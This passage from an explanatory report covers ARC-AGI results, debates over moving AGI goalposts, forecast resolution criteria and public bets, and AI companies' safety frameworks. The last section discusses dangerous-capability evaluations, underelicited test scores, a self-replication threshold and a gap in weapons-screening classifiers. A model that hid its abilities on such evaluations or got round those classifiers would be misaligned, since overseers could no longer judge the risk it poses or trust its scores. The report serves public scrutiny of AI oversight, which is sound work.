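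| Model | Reported | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | not reported |

The harness can't explain the whole rise, because GPT-6 Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol under the minimal conditions two months later. ARC Prize attributes part of this increase to Astra's notes, in which the model invented a compact algebraic shorthand for the objects, the rules and its planned moves. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected Astra's score. It ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% across the six reasoning settings, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness.

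At its highest reasoning setting with the adapter, Astra also used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected even an AI that could finish the games to need far more exploration than a person, and it acknowledged that this was wrong. Leading models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, use about as many moves as people do. However, the 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, compared with roughly $13 for a human attempt.

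Astra's results suggest that it worked the games out as it played, rather than recalling leaked solutions. The semi-private games could have leaked, because ARC Prize has to send them to developers' servers and relies on agreements that the developers will not keep them. But a model that had memorized the solutions should have done well in either harness, and Astra lost more than a third of its score when it had to rely on its notes.

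It is harder to rule out that OpenAI trained Astra on thousands of generated games in the same style, because we can't tell from the standard harness how Astra was trained. If OpenAI did this, the training carried over to private games that were designed to differ from the public ones. Astra would then have a broader skill than earlier models could have gained from the imitation puzzles, but the skill may still be limited to small grid games. ARC Prize itself points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks.

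Rankings also depend on the harness. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% with its provider's harness. Scores from providers' harnesses are probably more useful to buyers, since customers use these models with memory switched on. For comparing the models themselves, the standard harness has the advantage of testing them all under the same conditions, though those conditions may suit some models better than others.

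ARC Prize has also loosened its spending rule in practice. The ARC Prize testing policy caps a semi-private run at $10,000, but every published Astra run on those games cost more than $17,000. Enforcing the cap would have kept the best evidence about the model off the leaderboard.

### The results of December 2026

ARC Prize released the results of its 2026 contest on December 4. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2, up from the previous year's winning score of 24%. According to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026), it won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Three other teams passed 85%, the threshold for a $150,000 bonus under ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* rules.

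These systems ran offline, without help from a commercial model, and their success counts against Chollet's 2019 claim. He had expected a human-level solver to be able to learn a wide range of other tasks from a few examples. The contest rewards programs built for the puzzles, and such programs can solve many of them without that breadth. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter model, tiny by current standards, that scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. They also adapted their method to find equations in scientific data, so it has uses beyond puzzles, but neither system is close to being a general worker.

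In the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest, the research company Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. The $700,000 grand prize for that test is still unclaimed.

### Has ARC Prize moved the goalposts?

Critics compare what Chollet said a solution would show in 2019 and 2024 with what he and ARC Prize said after systems began to succeed. The main statements are these:

| Date | What Chollet or ARC Prize said | Best score at the time |
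|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A human-level solver could learn a wide range of tasks from a few examples | none yet |
| June 2024 | A model scoring about 80% would "quite possibly" mean AGI, though ideally one trained only on core knowledge | about a third, first test |
| December 2024 | Passing is not AGI, which will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI | 87.5%, first test |
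| March 2026 | The gap between AI and people is "definitionally a moving target" | 0.5%, third test |
| September 2026 | Astra is meaningful progress towards generalization, but not AGI | 99.9%, third test |

The critics' best evidence is Chollet's remark in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Six months later OpenAI's o3 passed 80%, and he said it was not AGI. He could fairly answer that o3 did not meet his condition, since OpenAI had trained it on far more than core knowledge, including ARC puzzles. But people can easily overlook a qualifier like "ideally" until a test has been beaten.

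Chollet had put his doubts about the first test on record before o3 beat it. In a technical report that ARC Prize published on December 6, 2024, two weeks before the o3 announcement, he and his colleagues disclosed that the teams in the 2020 contest had, between them, solved 49% of the private puzzles, so brute force could solve many of them. This was a specific fault in the puzzles, regardless of who had solved them. They also announced plans for a second test.

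ARC Prize's definition of AGI has hardly changed since Chollet's 2019 account. In 2026 it still described AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. But ARC Prize now claims less about what passing one test of that ability would show. Experience with the first two tests justified this change, much as the designers of the Winograd schemas had to reconsider after AI systems beat their test. ARC Prize would be more convincing if it said plainly that the 2019 claim was too strong.

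ARC Prize arguably relaxed its standard for the third test. *ARC-AGI-3* had defined beating the test as matching human efficiency on private games seen for the first time. Astra did this with its provider's adapter, and ARC Prize said the model had met the standard. However, ARC Prize's launch rules had favoured a minimal interface, and no model has matched people under the standard harness. ARC Prize had also said at launch that saturating the test would not prove AGI.

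The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs* quotes ARC Prize as saying in July 2025, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI". This doesn't mean that AGI will have arrived when the gap on that test closes, because other gaps may remain.

Each ARC-AGI version is designed around what AI can't yet do, so scores will always start low. As with tests made of questions that models fail, these low scores show that a weakness exists but not how much it matters. How long each version lasted is more informative: five years for the first, about eleven months for the second and just over five months for the third. The tests measured different things, so these periods don't give a precise rate of progress, but they are hard to reconcile with the impression that AI is standing still, which a launch score below 1% can give.

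ARC Prize began work on a fourth test before any AI system had beaten the third. In July 2026, when that work was already under way, the best official score on the third test was 7.8%, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Faisal reports that the fourth test should arrive in the first quarter of 2027 and will test invention, meaning tasks that require new ideas instead of applying known ones.

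That could be a larger change than either of the previous two. The first three tests were persuasive because ordinary people could do what the machines could not. Most people rarely invent anything, which is why Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues had objected in *Nature* to demanding revolutionary discoveries from machines. ARC Prize may find small acts of invention that come easily to people, and it has calibrated every version so far against human results. If it doesn't find any, a low score on the fourth test would not show that AI falls short of ordinary people, and by Chollet's December 2024 criterion it would not count against a claim of AGI.

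## When is it fair to change the standard, and how can forecasts fix it in advance?

ARC Prize had a good reason to claim less for its puzzles once AI systems had solved them. But almost anyone who changes a standard can give a reason, so we need a way to judge those reasons. The philosopher Imre Lakatos dealt with a similar problem in science, where researchers rarely drop a theory after its first failed prediction and are often right not to.

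### Neptune and the epicycles

Lakatos judged a research programme, a series of theories built on the same core ideas, by how its supporters respond to contrary evidence. A programme is progressive if their changes to the theory lead to new predictions, some of which come true. It is degenerating if each change only accounts for the evidence that prompted it.

An essay by gus1365199 in *Summits and Goalposts* applies this contrast to AI, using two examples from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be. Johann Galle pointed a telescope there in 1846 and found Neptune. Astronomers who placed the Earth at the centre of the universe had kept adding epicycles, small circles along which the planets supposedly moved. These fitted past observations but led to no new discoveries.

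Suppose a program passes a reading test, and a critic of AI says that it only matches phrases and doesn't follow the plot. If that is true, the program should do much worse on stories told out of order, and the critic can check whether it does. A critic who says only that the program lacks "real" understanding is protecting the original view without making a new prediction that can be checked.

gus1365199 considers ARC-AGI progressive because its makers design each version to measure a specific ability, such as exploration. That is partly right, since ARC Prize did predict how efficiently AI would explore its games and admitted its mistake when GPT-6 Astra did better. But a low score at launch is not a new prediction of this kind, because the designers choose tasks that they know current models find hard.

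A change that yields a new prediction can still be wrong. Urbain Le Verrier, who had calculated Neptune's position, proposed another planet to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. His proposal was still better than an epicycle, because astronomers could look for the planet and learn that he was wrong.

### Four checks

Lakatos's contrast suggests four questions to ask about a changed standard:

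1. **Did the person state the old standard in advance?** If not, they made no prediction that could fail.
2. **Do they give credit for meeting it?** Someone who learns from a result admits that the machine did what they had said it couldn't.
3. **Is there an independent reason why the old standard was a poor proxy?** The reason should identify a fault in the test that anyone can check, and it should apply whoever passes.
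4. **Would the new standard be fair to a human?** If most people would fail it, a machine's failure can't show that it lacks ordinary human intelligence.

Promoters of AI usually lower standards rather than raise them. To do this fairly, they should admit that the AI missed the original standard and ask whether anyone would accept the lower one from a person.

People sometimes fail to state a standard because they didn't know they held it. A student of gus1365199 had close friends she knew only through text. When she thought about AI companions, she realized she had always assumed that she and her friends would meet if one of them were ever nearby. Her discovery was honest, although it came late. In such cases the other three questions matter more.

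The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a sceptic, passes all four checks. When language models began to pass the Turing test, he wrote in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that it hardly mattered. He had never adopted Turing's standard, and he had made the same complaint in 2014, when a chatbot posing as a teenager fooled some judges. He gave the new systems some credit, calling them better than the earlier generation. His independent reason was that fooling ordinary people is easier than fooling a trained judge. In 2014 he had also proposed a replacement test, in which a program would watch any television show and answer questions about it, as most adults can.

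Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did less well with his March 2025 prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a scorecard of prominent predictions, counts this as a miss. That October, Amodei said it was true within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. This narrower claim may well be true and important, but it differs from the original prediction, which gave a figure and a date without specifying whose code he meant. He did not concede that the broader prediction had failed, and he gave no independent reason for measuring it at companies that adopted AI coding early.

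### Metaculus and the letter of the question

Forecasters try to avoid such disputes by writing the standard down first. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, two long-running questions ask when AI will become general. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set the easier one. A 2023 copy from Our World in Data (2023) requires a single unified system to meet all the criteria. The harder question appears in full in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on a site where people bet play money. The criteria are as follows:

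| Question | Criterion | Has any system met it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Disputed |
| Weakly general | Score 90% on Winograd schemas | Yes |
| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | The score, yes; the training condition is unverified |
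| Weakly general | Explore 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after under 100 hours of play | Specialized programs have, with far more play |
| General | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and judges trying to unmask the machine | No known trial |
| General | Assemble a detailed model Ferrari from instructions | No known demonstration |
| General | Average 90% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects | Yes |
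| General | Solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in APPS at the first attempt | Developers rarely report it |

In October 2025 the median forecasts were October 2027 for the weaker system and June 2033 for the stronger one. These dates are hard to interpret because some users may be forecasting when the criteria will be met, and others when AGI as they understand it will arrive.

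Test results may not match the ability they are meant to measure. Most of the tasks are short, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to manage a month-long project. A system that could do every office job would fail if it couldn't assemble the Ferrari. Commercial chatbots can also fail a Turing test for reasons unrelated to ability. A judge could ask how to make a chemical weapon and identify the chatbot by its polite refusal.

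A worse problem with the Loebner criterion is that the prize no longer exists. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* reports that the organizers last ran it in 2019, without judges. It also argues that the Loebner criterion is the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. Jones and Bergen's trials don't clearly meet it, since their interrogators were students and online workers who mostly made small talk. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) resolved as "Ambiguous" in March 2025. In Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, 791 forecasters put the chance at 60%.

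Written criteria can also change. Manifold's copy of the harder question requires at least 75% on every MMLU subject as well as the 90% average. The version in Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised*, from February 2026, requires only the average. The change is easy to defend. Researchers who checked MMLU in 2024 found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined, so a perfect model might score below 75% in that subject. But Manifold's play-money market still displays the old criteria even though it is supposed to follow those on Metaculus, so its traders could disagree about a model that averages 92% and scores 70% in virology.

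Other disputes arise because the question omits an important condition. On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4 scored 84.3% in 2023 when it could run code. In the comments on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), one reader asked why the score didn't count, since the Metaculus question didn't rule out running code. Another replied that a comment from early 2022 had banned calculators, because a program can solve some problems by trying a thousand possible answers. The ban was sensible, but the question itself should have included it.

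Traders in Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* argued over whether the system itself had to exist before the contest or just the technical capability. One worried that a forecaster would admit to being wrong by the letter but still claim to be right in spirit.

### Bets with fixed terms

A public bet gives both sides a reason to settle the wording beforehand. The economist Bryan Caplan made one in January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm. Under the terms in Caplan's *AI Bet!*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett wins $500 if an AI gets an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by January 30, 2029. Caplan grades the exams as if a student had written them. Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who can replace an unfair exam with an earlier one. If they exclude more than four exams, the bet is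 off.

According to Barnett's *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Caplan had won all 24 of his previous bets. But within three months GPT-4 had taken the same midterm and scored 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. In Bet On It's *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he first suspected contamination, since he had published the exam on his blog. He then tested this by giving GPT-4 a new exam, and *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (Caplan, 2023) reports that it earned another A. Two A's don't meet the terms of the bet, which can run until 2029, but Caplan didn't try to change how much an A counted.

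Marcus has a larger bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. They describe four as tasks ordinary adults might be expected to do, such as following a new film, and two as expert work, such as writing legal briefs without invented cases. The other four are at the limit of human ability and include writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries.

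An AI has to do at least two of the four hardest tasks to reach eight, and hardly any person could do eight. The list would therefore be unfair to humans as a minimum standard for general intelligence. But Marcus and Brundage say only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, which doesn't imply that seven would be evidence against it.

Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if he loses, and Brundage will give $20,000 if he loses. At those odds, Brundage needs to be about 91% sure of winning for the bet to be worth taking. Early forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. The bet is still open, but the two have already clarified the terms by specifying obituaries of *New York Times* quality and replacing "arbitrary" mathematical proofs with a test on 20 papers. They made these changes before either had won or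 lost, which is the best time to do it.

Elon Musk has twice passed up bets that would have fixed the terms of his AI forecasts. After he predicted AGI by 2029, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered him a bet in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, but he didn't take it. In 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, by Marcus, describes a second offer, which an investor raised to $10 million, and Musk didn't take that either. AI Forecast Ledger counts the prediction for 2025 as missed, but without agreed terms a defender can always choose a measure on which it came true.

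### How forecasts of scores have fared

Precise forecasts are easier to make for benchmark scores, because the scoring rule already exists. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict the best scores on four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. The best score on MATH was then 6.9%, and Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasters expected more than 50% by 2025. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that the score passed 50% in the first year. Progress was slower than predicted on a robustness test, which uses images deliberately altered to mislead a model.

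The MATH result came out on the day the forecast ended. Had it come out a day later, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too high. A small change in timing can therefore change how accurate a forecast for a single date looks, but the result did surprise the forecasters. Steinhardt had also paid a group with a strong record to predict the score for 2026, and it had given only about a one-in-four chance of exceeding 50.3%.

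People learned from this. By June 2023 the MATH score was 69.6%, close to the middle of Steinhardt's new forecast. He judged that AI experts had forecast these benchmarks better than superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records on many subjects. But Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored answers to 38 questions from a 2022 contest, on topics from AI to pandemics, and found the two groups about equally accurate.

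A later survey asked 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, to forecast the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results:

| What they forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 (Steinhardt's contest) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, June 2022 (Steinhardt's contest) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
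| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking exercises | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The miss on SWE-bench Verified may reflect the test more than the models. The forecasters had predicted 88%, but OpenAI's later audit implies that a model could score only about 84% without passing seriously flawed tasks. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, also forecast too high a score. It predicted 85% by the middle of 2025, when the best score was 74.5%. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which reports these figures, estimates that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions ran at about 65% of the pace it had described.

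In 2026 the errors went the other way. In January, Ajeya Cotra listed ten tasks and gave the easier five an 80% chance, and the harder five a 20% chance, of being within AI's reach by December. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she judged in August that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Models had already beaten a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at that year's mathematics olympiad. She had also predicted that AI would probably not write a paper fit for a top mathematics journal. By August AI had proved new theorems, and although it perhaps couldn't explain them well enough to publish, she called her own prediction beaten "in spirit".

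Expert panels were even slower to expect breakthroughs in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is about a 6% chance in the first year. About a year later, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge used Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. One event can't show that the 60% was wrong, but a solution that early was unlikely at that rate.

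### Right about the score, wrong about the consequence

Forecasting a benchmark score mostly means extending a trend on a fixed set of tasks, but forecasting its consequences also requires a theory of how the score relates to the world. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades, disagree mainly about that relation. Someone who shares Erdil's view can predict rapid gains on benchmarks and still expect slow change elsewhere. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 forecast scores about as accurately as those who expected it later, so accuracy on scores did little to show whose broader view was right.

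Part of the gap comes from the choice of tasks. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves huge programs and many jobs at once. Cotra notes that she picked her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

Small errors also compound over long jobs. Suppose a wedding requires 100 separate arrangements and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, it completes the whole job without a mistake only 37% of the time, though it would score 99% on a benchmark of single arrangements. In August, Cotra thought an AI-organized wedding was still far off.

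Consequences do not always lag behind scores. The forecasters of 2025 were roughly right about the scores but underestimated revenue by almost half. Epoch AI found that an outdated starting figure explained some of the error, but actual growth was also far faster than most forecasters had assumed. Customers will pay for a model that does part of a job well, and no benchmark in the survey measured how much they would pay.

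### Writing a criterion that will hold

These cases suggest that a good resolution criterion, the written test that decides whether a forecast came true, should name a judge who has no stake in the answer. Caplan grades the exams in his own bet, but Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok. The harder Metaculus question is weaker on this point, because a "confident credible statement" by the system's developers can settle it.

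A forecast should also name a substitute in case the test disappears. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI deleted the category, so nobody could score the answers. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, avoids this problem in a forecast about day-long software tasks by naming the evaluation group METR "and/or other publicly available evaluations". Specifying which evaluation takes precedence if they disagree would be safer still.

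A criterion based on several indicators is harder to meet by fitting a system to specific benchmarks. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), by Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, combines benchmark scores with a robot that washes dishes and a self-driving car that rarely makes mistakes. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, they win if no more than one indicator occurs by the end of 2025. Such a rule has to specify how many indicators are enough. The annual *State of AI Report* graded its last ten predictions as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, notes that the report judges a prediction on all its conditions instead of the easiest one.

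Finally, forecasters should say beforehand what passing a test would show. Lee objects that the same report now predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. By contrast, the expert panel in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) worked from a definition. As Lee describes it, AGI must outperform the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median date was 2050, which may be badly wrong, but people will be able to check it against the definition.

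The company that promised an "autonomous bookkeeper" by December could have written its promise this way. An accountants' association chooses 40 small firms whose books the company has never seen. The software closes one month's accounts for each firm without human help, and two accountants who don't know who prepared them look for errors. The company succeeds if at least 38 sets need no correction and at least 30 of the firms choose to pay for a second month. If the association withdraws, a named auditing firm takes over. Passing would show that the software can do routine monthly accounts for small firms, and the company would agree in advance not to advertise it for tax investigations.

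## How do AI companies' safety frameworks use capability tests, and how have their thresholds changed?

Since 2023 the leading AI companies have also set standards in advance for their own models. These standards use safety thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026).

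Evaluators can't let a model help build a real weapon, so they test it on safer tasks that resemble parts of the work. Most of these are rule-out tests, in which a company treats failure as evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability. For instance, a model that can't plan a routine laboratory procedure probably can't guide a novice through a much longer one. Passing is much weaker evidence that a model has the ability, because it may manage the easy part and fail at the rest. Once models saturate a rule-out test, it no longer helps companies decide whether a model has the dangerous ability.

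The dangerous error in a safety test is a score that is too low, whereas the usual worry with ordinary benchmarks is a score that is too high. Scores can easily come out too low when testers don't draw out the model's full ability. In an October 2024 review of its policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts.

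### Two thresholds in three frameworks

The table compares one biological and one AI-research threshold from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | "High": it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | It helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm |
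| AI research | It could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of AI progress | "High": it helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates |
| Evidence | An overall argument from tests, expert judgement and other sources | Automated tests, then closer studies such as expert testing or laboratory trials | Early-warning tests, with alert levels set below the threshold itself |

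None of these definitions includes a benchmark score. Anthropic explains that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

OpenAI also has a level above High, called "Critical". A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development, as quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025).

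### Biology: from test scores to trials with people

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These include controls against theft of the model and filters that block help with weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* said the company had not determined whether the model needed them. Its policy required them unless it could show that the model was far enough below the capability threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*: "we at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it out".

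The best evidence came from a trial that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

| Help available | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
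| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |
| Anthropic's threshold | about 70% | 2.8 |

Opus 4 scored below the threshold, but the threshold was well within the margin of error. If the control score is held at 25%, a range of 50% to 76% for Opus 4 gives a ratio between 2.0 and 3.0. But every plan still contained critical failures. Anthropic could not have concluded confidently that the model was above or below the threshold, so applying the safeguards was the right decision.

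Later models made the quick tests uninformative. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 0.91 on a virology task, above the cut-off of 0.8. It also scored 48% on a set of virology questions with images, on which human experts averaged 22%. Anthropic did not repeat the trial with people for this model. It now reserves such trials for weaker models that might qualify for lighter protections, and applies ASL-3 protections to any model about as capable as Opus 4.

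That policy determines which safeguards to use but leaves open how dangerous the models are. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most tests it can run quickly, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing is weak evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available before such studies finished. Even a good trial measures only part of the threat. Two days of planning differ from months of practical work, and experts disagree about how much hands-on skill the work requires.

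OpenAI has made similar precautionary decisions. In July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice do severe harm. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity for Astra, a model it had not yet released. Because Critical capability calls for safeguards during development, uncertainty alone can now affect how a company trains a model.

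Safeguards also have to work once a threshold triggers them. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had previously missed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for weapons content.

### AI research: from test scores to a staff survey

Under the policy in force until February 2026, a model reached Anthropic's lower threshold for AI research if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic used several kinds of evidence to check whether Opus 4.6 had reached it. The model scored at or near the ceiling on most tasks in one internal set of research tests. On a second set it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 cut-off for ruling out entry-level ability, which the designer of the tests had chosen by judgement. It also solved about 21 of the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

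Most of Anthropic's tests were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model, with better supporting software, would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none thought so. They said the model lacked judgement about what to work on and couldn't manage a vague task for a week.

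The evaluation group METR examined the survey in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and found several problems:

- Five people had first given a different answer, and Anthropic then contacted them to clarify. One of them never directly answered the question. METR (2026), summarizing its original review, objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no.
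- The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could have reported exactly the same result.
- The survey told staff that it was a main input for deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".
- People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

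METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this conclusion on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody credibly reported the model automating a field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

Unlike a benchmark, a survey can draw on what staff see when the model attempts long, vague tasks. But these respondents worked for the company whose release decision depended on their answers. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option for chances below 1%. It also wanted earlier indicators, such as trends in how efficiently researchers use computing power. Outside Anthropic, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting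 harder to measure in publicly available models.

### The revisions in order

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had reached the entry-level threshold was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy. The table lists the main documented changes to Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds and to the promises attached to them. It draws mostly on the changelog in Anthropic's current policy.

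| Date and company | Before | After | Stated reason | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Anthropic | A model's ability to copy itself and adapt triggers stronger safeguards | It triggers more testing and preparation | The levels first chosen don't call for those safeguards | Looser |
| October 2024, Anthropic | No threshold for AI research | A threshold for significantly advancing AI development | Fast progress could outrun risk assessment | Stricter |
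| October 2024, Anthropic | Tests named in advance, every three months | An argument that the model is far from each threshold, every six months | Fixed tests miss new risks, and short intervals forced rushed work | Looser on timing, more flexible on method |
| March 2025, Anthropic | Define each safety level before reaching the one below | Reconsider all thresholds when safeguards go up a level | Thresholds don't fall into neat levels | Looser |
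| April 2025, OpenAI | Four risk levels, with persuasion as a category | Two levels, without persuasion | Sharper focus, and persuasion doesn't fit the definition of severe harm | Clearer, but narrower |
| May 2025, Anthropic | ASL-3 security excludes only insiders working for states | It excludes all sophisticated insiders | Theft by a few employees adds little to these risks | Looser |
| February 2026, Anthropic | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Company plans, separate from recommendations to the industry | A company that pauses alone may leave less careful ones in front | Looser promise, more reporting |
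| February 2026, Anthropic | Lower research threshold at one entry-level researcher | Threshold at large, top-tier research teams | Preset levels had proved ambiguous | Looser |
| April 2026, Anthropic | Two years of AI progress in one | Double the rate of progress in capabilities, not researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording ambiguous | Clearer |
| May 2026, Anthropic | New weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 | Weapons comparable to COVID-19 or worse, where AI replaces rare specialists | To match the threat more closely | Stricter on harm, narrower on AI's role |
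| July 2026, Anthropic | Unclear whether AI's help counts if overall progress isn't speeding up | It doesn't count | The threshold should mark the start of self-reinforcing progress | Clearer, and harder to meet |

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI also promised stronger requirements for what counts as sufficiently reducing a risk, but reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

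OpenAI changed its rules again in 2026. In August, shortly after the finding about Astra, Axios reported that the company would rewrite them. In November, OpenAI described stricter procedures in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company now requires safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough. A model also needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before its release.

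### How much faster is "twice as fast"?

Anthropic called its April 2026 change a clarification, but the two readings of the old wording are far apart. The policy gives an example in which, in a normal year, a company uses three times as much computing power and makes its methods three times as efficient. Together these are worth a ninefold increase in computing power. Double the rate means two such years in one, or

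$$9 \times 9 = 81$$

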